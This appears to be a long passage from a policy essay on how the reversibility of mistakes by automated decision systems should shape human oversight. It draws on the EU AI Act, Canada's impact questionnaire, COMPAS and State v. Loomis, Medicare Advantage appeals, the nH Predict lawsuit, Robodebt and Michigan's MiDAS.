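The OECD's three-part account of severity follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which tell companies how to prevent and deal with harm to people's rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, quotes the UN's definition of remediability: the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm.

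The UN's guide to the principles explains that any one of three things can make a harm severe: its scale, its scope or its irremediable character. A company therefore can't treat permanent damage to a few people as less severe just because everyone else is unaffected. In a points system it could, because a low score for scope would offset a high score for permanence.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones, or with those that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. Suppose a hospital's software has overcharged thousands of patients and is also about to send one patient's diagnosis to an employer. The hospital can refund the patients next week, but it has to stop the message today. Principle 24 allows it to stop the message first, even if the overcharging is the larger problem overall.

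This rule comes close to treating reversibility separately from stakes. However, it governs the order in which a company acts, not how much a system may do without a person's approval. The principles are also voluntary unless a government turns them into law, and companies largely assess severity themselves.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider how grave, reversible and likely a possible harm is, and how many people it could reach. They then plan how to avoid or reduce the harm, and how to restore or compensate people if it happens anyway.

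HUDERIA lists reversibility separately, so an assessor has to consider it, and a reader can see what the assessor concluded. But HUDERIA is voluntary too, and it does not fix how much each factor should count, so two assessors could agree that a harm is irreversible and still recommend different oversight. Canada's questionnaire is more predictable because identical answers always produce the same level. The drawback is that its designers have to choose the weights in advance for every kind of decision.

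Small decisions that add up complicate assessments of both reversibility and stakes. The Alan Turing Institute warns that cumulative effects are often harder to notice than harm a project causes directly.

### Article 7 of the EU's AI Act

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the law's high-risk list. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including how independently the system acts, whether a person can override it, and whether the people affected could avoid relying on its output. Another is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available.

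Under the same provision, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily corrigible or reversible. This stops a developer from arguing, for example, that a wrong diagnosis is harmless because a hospital can delete it from the patient's record. The patient might already have had unnecessary surgery by then.

It also makes the reversibility factor much less useful to the Commission. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already on the list. The outcomes that would justify adding a use are therefore the same ones the law treats as hard to reverse. A discriminatory loan refusal and a wrongful deportation both count as hard to reverse, even though a bank can still grant the loan.

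The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law already gives people effective redress, not counting claims for damages. A developer therefore can't keep a use off the list by pointing out that victims could sue for compensation. This keeps remediability separate from reversibility, which is reasonable where money would only partly make up for the harm.

Article 7 affects oversight only by helping to determine whether a use is added to the list of high-risk uses. Once a use is listed, the general duties for high-risk systems apply whether its mistakes are fairly easy or impossible to repair. Article 7 gives developers no guidance on how to use the flexibility in Article 14 for mistakes that are hard to repair.

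### What adding up the factors loses

Canada's questionnaire adds its factors together, so an irreversible impact adds the same number of points whether the harm is slight or severe. In the lasting-harm model, reversibility matters more as the stakes rise. If correction removes 90% of the harm from a mistake, losing the ability to correct it adds 9 units of lasting harm when the mistake does 10 units of damage and 900 units when it does 1,000.

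Adding points can also rank systems in an order that few people would defend. Software that decides whether people may stay in Canada could get the highest possible impact score but only 28 points on everything else, because it follows simple published rules and uses data from one department. Its total of 80 would put it in Level II. A program that handles requests for small refunds could score only 14 points for impact but 74 on everything else, because it uses a secret algorithm and sensitive data from many sources. Its total of 88 would put it in Level III, so the 2023 directive would have required a person to approve the refunds but not the decisions about who may stay.

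Real cases are unlikely to be this extreme, since decisions with grave effects usually involve sensitive personal data as well. It also makes sense to score data and secrecy, because poor data makes mistakes more likely and a secret algorithm can make them harder to find. Averaging also prevents one careless answer from determining the result. These are reasons to count the other factors, but not to let a low score for data cancel out a permanent harm.

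Canada could keep the questionnaire and add a minimum level, such as Level III, for any system whose mistakes could do serious, irreversible harm, whatever its total score. The 2024 review already proposed a list of uses that would be unacceptable regardless of score, including police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime.

The word "serious" would be necessary, because a minimum that depended on irreversibility alone would cover trivial acts, such as sending a routine email. Supporters of the stakes view are therefore right that reversibility is not enough on its own, but they are less convincing when they say that it needs no separate place in a rule. In Mathews, permanence was part of the private interest and still helped to decide the case, because the judges could consider what harm back payment would not repair, whereas a questionnaire has no judge to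 notice when one answer should outweigh the others.

A minimum would also give departments a stronger reason to describe their decisions as reversible. Employment and Social Development Canada was able to do so without explaining how anyone would find and repair a mistake. If that description determined whether a person had to make the final decision, someone outside the department would need to check it.

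## Why medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing differ

Checking whether a decision can really be undone means tracing a mistake to its consequences. Diagnosis and sentencing are useful test cases because many people who would let an opaque program read their scans object to one that helps a judge choose a sentence.

Two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, judged medical and criminal uses of AI differently. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 36 members of the public heard from experts for several days and voted on three imaginary systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, the second gave partial explanations and was as accurate as an expert, and the third explained nothing but was more accurate than an expert. For diagnosing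 strokes, 86% chose the third system, and 92% chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only 25% chose it for screening job applications, and 22% for a criminal case.

Reversibility doesn't easily explain these votes. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries, the criminal case was about whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer them rehabilitation. A mistake there is probably easier to put right than a missed stroke. Stakes don't explain the votes either, since a stroke can kill. The jurors talked more about the purpose of an explanation, which they thought an offender or a job applicant could learn from, and they worried more about biased data outside medicine. The witnesses may also have influenced them, since the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney in the medical cases, but from experts rather than a defendant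 in the criminal case.

People may accept opacity in medicine mainly when they expect better results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes particularly low trust in AI as the main diagnostic tool. In an American survey in *Position* (2026), most people preferred AI that reasons like a human over an equally accurate alternative, for both medical allocations and bail.

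### Four mistakes

Suppose software flags a healthy woman's mammogram and a radiologist agrees that it looks suspicious. The clinic calls her back for more images and, if those leave doubt, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. She has an anxious wait, but doctors usually find the mistake before treating her for cancer. They don't need to know why the software flagged the scan, because the next test examines her breast directly.

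If the software and the radiologist miss a tumour instead, the clinic sends the woman home without further tests because her result appears clear. The mistake usually stays hidden until she notices a symptom or goes to her next screening.

Suppose a program gives a high risk score to a man who would never have reoffended on probation, and the judge sends him to prison for four years. Nobody can observe how he would have behaved on probation, so he cannot show that the score was wrong. If he keeps out of trouble after his release, officials may credit the prison. If he reoffends, the score will seem right, even if prison was the cause. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites a warning from the American Bar Association that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend.

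A wrongly low score is much easier to discover. If the judge gives a dangerous man probation and he robs a shop, the police and the judge will find out, but discovering the mistake does not undo the harm to the shopkeeper.

Judges therefore have more to fear from wrongly releasing someone than from wrongly jailing them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges' reputations if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. Chesterman describes a Canadian survey in which lawyers and judges liked risk software partly because it offered this protection, although they did not think it especially reliable.

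### When the outcome is missing

In what researchers call the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines which cases have a label, the recorded outcome that a program learns from. Suppose a program rates 100 defendants as likely to miss their court date. Judges jail 80 of them and release 20, of whom 12 miss court. The program looks 60% accurate, but nobody knows what the other 80 would have done. It could have been right about anywhere from 12 to 92 of the 100, depending on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court.

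*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to base bail decisions only on whether the defendant would return to court. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those failed to appear, but there was no way to observe whether the detained defendants would have appeared if released.

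The researchers trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court. This shows that the program could identify risky people among those the judges released, but it doesn't show whether the program was right about the people in jail.

To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. They started with defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, so the outcomes were known, and examined whom the program would have jailed first. The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the risk predicted by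 the program would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the program made every decision. It could jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing missed court dates, or cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. These figures are less certain because the program would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would behave from similar people whom judges had released. A judge might have noticed something missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. The results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information. If the estimates are roughly right, judges jailed many people who would have returned to court but had no way to prove it.

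The missing outcomes also affect how developers build a program. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail missed court, because the rest were in custody. The paper compared five ways of handling detained defendants in the data, including assuming that all of them would have come to court and assuming that none would. The data cannot show which assumption is right, yet the choice sometimes affected the predictions more than the type of model did. Two teams could therefore use the same records to build programs that disagree about a defendant.

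De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that medicine has missing outcomes too. A surgeon who removes a small tumour will never learn whether it would have stayed harmless, which is one reason overdiagnosis is hard to measure. But a hospital can follow the women it sent home and count the cancers that appear, as the MASAI researchers did. A court could release a random sample of defendants with high scores to see how many offend, but few judges or voters would accept the risk.

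### State v. Loomis

Police arrested Eric Loomis in February 2013 after a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. On scales of 1 to 10, Loomis scored high for pretrial risk, general risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge to consider them when sentencing Loomis. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years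 in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the software's secrecy kept him from checking its accuracy, that the scores described groups of people and not him, and that they wrongly took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court responded to Loomis's complaint about secrecy by saying that he had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him. He could correct those facts and argue that the scores were wrong. This only partly answers his complaint, because if the list counted one arrest too many, he could point out the error but could not show how much it had raised his score.

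The court agreed that basing a sentence mainly on group data could violate a defendant's rights, but said the score was only one of several factors. It also thought taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS risk scores when deciding whether to keep a low-risk offender out of prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence on their own. But deciding that someone can't live safely in the community often means sending them to prison, so a judge may find it hard to use the score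 for one decision and ignore it for the other.

The court also required any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment to warn the judge that:

- the maker has kept secret how the software weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
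- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
- its developers designed it to help prison and probation officials, not for sentencing

These warnings give judges reasons to be cautious but don't help anyone identify which scores are wrong. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim nobody can test.

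In separate opinions, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider the score but not rely on it, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked, and the lawyers for both sides had few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had refused a written submission from the company that made COMPAS.

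### Time served and the death penalty

The court ruled in July 2016, almost three years after a local newspaper reported Loomis's sentence. If he had won, he would have got a new hearing and perhaps a shorter sentence. The court could have counted the time he had already served towards the new sentence, but it could not have given that time back. US federal law offers up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, but only to people who can show they were innocent, so someone who was guilty but got too long a sentence receives nothing under it.

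An execution rules out even early release, and the US Supreme Court has treated this as a reason to require more procedure beforehand. In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), it struck down automatic death sentences for first-degree murder. According to the main opinion, courts need to be more certain that death is the right punishment because it is final. According to the main opinion in Lockett v. Ohio (1978), parole or a later court ruling can change a prison sentence, but nothing can change a death sentence once it has been carried out. Whoever chooses the sentence in a death penalty case must therefore be free to consider almost any aspect of the defendant's character or crime that might justify a lesser one.

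Supporters of the stakes view can reply that death is also a more severe punishment than prison. The Court mentioned both severity and finality in these cases, so the cases do not fully distinguish the two views. But the comparison with parole in Lockett is specifically about whether anyone can correct the sentence later.

Finality can also count against a prisoner. In Herrera v. Collins (1993), the Court held that new evidence of innocence does not normally entitle someone on death row to have a federal court reopen their case after a fair trial. One of its reasons was that the legal system needs cases to end.

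Some protections that began in death penalty cases have spread to other sentences. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on confidential information that the defence had not seen and so could not deny or explain. Wisconsin's appeal court later applied the same reasoning to a prison sentence, saying it saw no reason to limit it to the death penalty. Loomis relied on both cases but lost because he had seen his scores. A right to see the evidence can therefore matter even when a court could still change the sentence.

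### Irreversible diagnoses and repairable sentences

Later tests don't catch every medical mistake in time. If a pathologist wrongly finds cancer in a tissue sample, a surgeon may remove a healthy breast. Doctors treating a stroke may have only a few hours to give a drug that dissolves the clot, which leaves little time to check the diagnosis. The drug can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by bleeding.

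Some sentences are fairly easy to undo. A court can refund a fine or end a short period of supervision early. In Nelson v. Colorado (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that after a court overturns a conviction, the state must return the costs, fees and restitution that the person paid because of it. Colorado had required people to prove their innocence first.

| Wrong decision | What usually follows | How people find the mistake | What they cannot undo |
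|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a healthy mammogram | More tests | The tests find no cancer | The worry and discomfort |
| Finding cancer in a healthy tissue sample | Surgery | Someone may re-examine the tissue | The loss of healthy tissue |
| Fining an innocent person | Payment | The person appeals | Some of the trouble and embarrassment |
| Keeping a dangerous offender out of prison because of a low score | Supervision in the community | The offender commits another crime | The harm to the victim |
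| Imprisoning a harmless offender because of a high score | Years in custody | Usually nobody does | The time in prison |

A regulator who wrote one rule for healthcare and another for criminal justice would miss these differences. The oversight a decision needs depends on what happens after it, and institutions can often change that. For example, a hospital could have a second pathologist check the sample before surgery, which would prevent some mistakes even if the software stayed just as opaque.

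### What the other views explain

Evidence of accuracy explains much of the contrast. The MASAI randomised trial tested breast-screening software, but nobody had checked COMPAS on Wisconsin's population when Loomis was sentenced. Elsewhere, a New York study found that COMPAS predicted reoffending satisfactorily, with 71% accuracy, while a 2007 report for California's prison system found little evidence that it worked. A later California study was more favourable. Someone who cared only about proven accuracy could therefore accept the screening software and reject COMPAS.

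But accuracy is hard to measure when the decision itself determines which outcomes people can observe. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if defendants whom judges refused bail would not have reoffended. Judging a system by its record works best where people can discover its mistakes, which they must also do before they can reverse them.

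It is also unclear what an accurate sentence would be. The Wisconsin court lists deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public as purposes of sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because it depends on a narrower question, and they say it would be foolish to claim that predicting reoffending is enough to improve sentencing. No later event can show how much punishment a burglar deserved in the way that a later test can show whether a patient had a tumour.

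The stakes view explains why people want more oversight of both cancer diagnosis and imprisonment than of film recommendations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants, who cared more about interpretability when the stakes were high but put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two. High stakes alone don't explain why people would accept an opaque cancer diagnosis but not an opaque prison sentence.

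The duty to give reasons explains this better. Chesterman argues that a court's legitimacy depends on reasons the public can examine, not only on good results. Even if people of one race were statistically more likely to reoffend, a judge could not give them longer sentences for that reason. Meltzer (2024), a judge, adds in *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* that a defendant cannot cross-examine an opaque system. In one of Meltzer's examples, a program was 99% confident that a photograph of a dragonfly showed a manhole cover. Unlike that mistake, which anyone can see in the photograph, a wrong risk score cannot be detected by looking at the defendant.

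This view has exceptions too. Juries convict people without giving reasons, although a judge can sometimes overrule them. *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* (Butts, 2020) argues that medicine also needs reasons. One program for diagnosing tuberculosis based its answers partly on which type of X-ray machine had taken the picture, and few patients would accept that as a reason. But unlike a defendant, who can't refuse a sentence, a patient can usually ask for another test or refuse treatment.

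### Punishment as condemnation

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from other unpleasant treatment because it expresses society's condemnation. A hospital that isolates an infectious patient may restrict their freedom as much as a short jail term would, but it doesn't condemn them for being ill.

Reversibility helps to explain why a death sentence needs more checks than a fine, but the duty to give reasons better explains why people object to opaque sentencing even when the punishment is small. Suppose a court used an opaque program to convict people of shoplifting and fine them $50. An independent check found every mistake within a day, and the court refunded those fines with interest and published an apology. There would be little lasting harm, but many people would still object that the court had called someone a thief without being able to say why.

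## Whether appeals undo wrong decisions

In the imaginary shoplifting court, an independent check covered every case. Most real institutions instead rely on people to appeal decisions made against them. The right to appeal makes a decision reversible in principle, but it corrects a mistake only if the affected person completes the process.

### The appeal chain

Where appeals are the only way to correct mistakes, the correction rate is the product of three shares:

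correction rate = share of wrongly treated people who learn of the decision × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

Suppose an office wrongly refuses some people a benefit, 90% of them find out about the refusal, 12% of those appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Appeals then correct fewer than 9% of the wrong refusals (0.9 × 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.086), even though the office could truthfully say that most appeals succeed.

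Better reviewers would help much less than more appeals. If everyone who appealed with a good case won, the correction rate would rise from 8.6% to 10.8%, while persuading twice as many people to appeal would raise it to 17.3%. In the earlier housing benefit model, a correction rate of 8.6% would raise the fast city's lasting harm from 0.815 to about 4.6 units per decision, almost as high as in the slow city.

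### Successful appeals and the error rate

Institutions usually know how many appeals succeed, but that figure can be a misleading guide to how many decisions were wrong. For example, in Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled Americans at public expense, and doctors need the insurer's approval before giving many of the costlier treatments. In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

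The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had coding experts and doctors review a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

Both figures can be right because people choose which refusals to contest. A doctor who knows that a request meets the rules has more reason to appeal. As with the disability appeals in Mathews, new documents can also change the result, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse the original request.

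Out of every 1,000 refusals that year, patients and doctors appealed about 75 and won a little over 60. If 130 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, appeals corrected at most a little under half of the wrong ones, and only about a quarter if half of the successful appeals depended on new documents.

A low success rate for appeals can also be misleading. If reviewers always deferred to the software, almost no appeal would succeed, and the software would look very accurate.

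In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. So for every 1,000 refusals, there were 115 appeals and about 93 full or partial reversals. Nobody appealed the other 885, and the share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected depends on how many of those 885 were wrong.

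| Share of the 885 uncontested refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals left standing | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 89 | 51% |
| 40% | 354 | 21% |
| 81%, the same as for appeals | 717 | 11% |

The table counts every successful appeal as a real mistake and every failed appeal as a correct refusal. The published figures are consistent with all four rows.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures, but they cover non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so they are not directly comparable. These insurers refused 12% of requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The insurers did not have to publish how many people appealed.

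Insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed refusals in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes (47%) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that in Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. If so, an independent reviewer can improve decisions even in cases it never reviews.

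### Nursing care and the nH Predict lawsuit

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for patients to recover in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all the requests. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals.

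*New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers, treats that 97% as the error rate of naviHealth's tools. This doesn't follow, because most patients never appealed. But the fact that almost all the appealed refusals were overturned is a good reason to check the others. LeadingAge also reports that appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, while the patients waited in hospital.

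In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a naviHealth program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

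The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgement. They say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that insurers reversed about 90% of the refusals that were appealed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, points out that the "90% error rate" in many news stories is this reversal rate on appeal. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide coverage. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, a trade publication, that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need.

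Medicare Advantage patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let patients sue UnitedHealth even though none of them had completed one. At this stage he had to accept their allegations as true. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few insurance claims that reached the late stages, so that no case reached a court. He also found the harm irreparable, because patients had to pay for care themselves or go without it while they appealed. He dismissed most of the legal claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two for breach of the insurance contract.

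No court has yet decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose care. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the program's data, rules or source code (*Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to cover all affected patients, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

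### Appeals against social media platforms

Appeals about social media posts take much less effort, because a platform can restore a deleted post almost at once. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of 2025, platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Maynard's count relies on the platforms' own reports and is dominated by TikTok, Meta and Google.

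Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year and users contest only a small share, so the share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is as uncertain as it is for American insurers. But most wrongful deletions do little harm, and a cheap appeal is a reasonable safeguard against them. It works less well for a post about tomorrow's protest, which is of little use if restored next week, or for a small business that loses customers while its account is suspended.

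Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that it decided more than 10,000, but it could examine the case itself in fewer than 3,000. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

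Platforms do not have to follow the centre's rulings. RTÉ reports that by the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out only about half of the reversals it had responded to. YouTube had not sent the centre any content by then, and the centre had decided just 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes.

### Robodebt

The Australian welfare debts described earlier came from a scheme called Robodebt, which the government expanded nationwide in 2016. The software averaged people's income, so someone who earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$750 every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

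The calculation was simple, but the people it affected could not see it. The early letters asked them to check their income online, but did not make clear that the software would average it and left out the helpline number. To disprove a debt, people often needed payslips that were several years old. If they could not find them, the government could take the money from their benefits or tax refund, or send private debt collectors.

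Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged his rulings nor changed the scheme. A challenge would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the software kept making the same mistake in other people's cases.

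Legal Aid lawyers then took the matter to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the government recalculated her debt and dropped it, so her case could not settle whether the method was lawful. Deanna Amato's case settled it in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts from averaging alone. The concession came more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. A Royal Commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need a change in the law.

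In 2021 the judge who approved a settlement for the victims found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Commission had also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and no payment could reverse those deaths.

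### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to run its unemployment insurance. Until August 2015, the system could issue a fraud finding against a person without any employee looking at the case. One of its methods, which resembled Robodebt's, could spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and treat the person as having worked in weeks when they had not.

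MiDAS sent suspects a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information, often only through an online account they had stopped using when they found a job. It did not give them the evidence they needed to respond. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty. They then had 30 days to appeal. Many first learned of the finding when the state seized their wages or tax refund, after the deadline had passed.

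The state demanded the benefits back and a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $2,000 would owe $10,000, plus interest at 12% a year.

After a federal lawsuit, the agency re-examined the fraud findings from this period and finished in August 2017. It reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of about 22,600 in which an employee had some part, so adding a person had helped but still left many errors. These percentages measure the system's accuracy much better than appeal figures could, because the agency also reviewed the cases of people who had never appealed.

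The agency refunded about $21 million. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could also sue the state for damages, and in October, nine years after MiDAS started, the state agreed to pay $20 million. Some people had declared bankruptcy by then, which a refund does not undo.

### An accurate system with an appeal

Robodebt and MiDAS were inaccurate and gave people no usable explanation. It is harder to choose between a system that explains its decisions and a more accurate one that offers appeals but no explanations. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, put choices like this to 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

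The researchers held five three-hour workshops in November and December 2019, with 12 people in each. After an introduction to machine learning, groups of six discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law, comparing three systems in each case. The main trade-off was between accuracy and some form of transparency (an explanation, an appeal or oversight). The researchers published no vote counts because the voting procedure changed between workshops.

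Some participants thought explanations mattered much less than accuracy or a chance to appeal. One American chose the most accurate system, provided people could appeal the score and discuss it with someone, because a technical explanation might make no sense anyway. But at another point the same person wanted to be shown how a system had reached its result. Other Americans said that nobody can appeal without an explanation, because the explanation gives them their grounds. One added that an explanation might show that there was no reason to appeal, or how to do better next time.

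German participants worried that if all employers used the same system, one mistake could get an applicant rejected by every employer. A rejected applicant can now try other employers, who may judge by other criteria. Many participants also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to find someone who can look beyond the formal criteria. An appeal to a person offers this only if that person is allowed to depart from the software's rules.

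The study cannot show how common any of these opinions are, because the groups were small and the cases were hypothetical. The reasons people gave are more useful. Participants disagreed partly because they had different kinds of appeal in mind. Someone who has to prove the mistake needs much more explanation beforehand than someone who expects a reviewer to investigate the whole case again.

### What a working appeal needs

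People need to receive notice of a decision where they will see it. The deadline for an appeal should run from when they receive it, which would have helped the people in Michigan who learned of the decisions against them from a missing tax refund. The notice should also make clear that software played a part, so people know to check for mechanical mistakes.

The notice has to give grounds that a person can use to challenge the decision. "We assumed that you earned A$750 in the fortnight ending 14 March" would have been enough for many Robodebt victims, and the government could have said it without publishing any code. Decisions made with more complex software need a fuller explanation. Eric Loomis could correct the facts behind his COMPAS score, but he could not show how much each fact had mattered. If an institution cannot give usable grounds, it should review the whole case when someone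 objects, without asking them to prove the mistake.

A decision should not take effect during an appeal if waiting for the outcome would do lasting harm. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the prospect of back payment helped persuade the Supreme Court that benefits could stop before the appeal was heard. The Minnesota judge in the nH Predict case made a similar distinction, citing an earlier ruling that found no irreparable harm because benefits had continued during the appeal. Suspending the decision also makes it easier for people to pursue their appeals, as the Court reasoned in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, though institutions will not recover all the money from those who lose. But suspending a denial does not help a patient whose care has not started, so the insurer would have to pay for the care provisionally or decide the appeal within a day or so.

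Reviewers need access to the evidence and the power to change the result, and Appeals Centre Europe often lacks both. Reviewers' rulings also have to last. If UnitedHealth did issue a new refusal after each successful appeal, patients gained little from winning. A rule against refusing the same request again on the same facts would prevent that.

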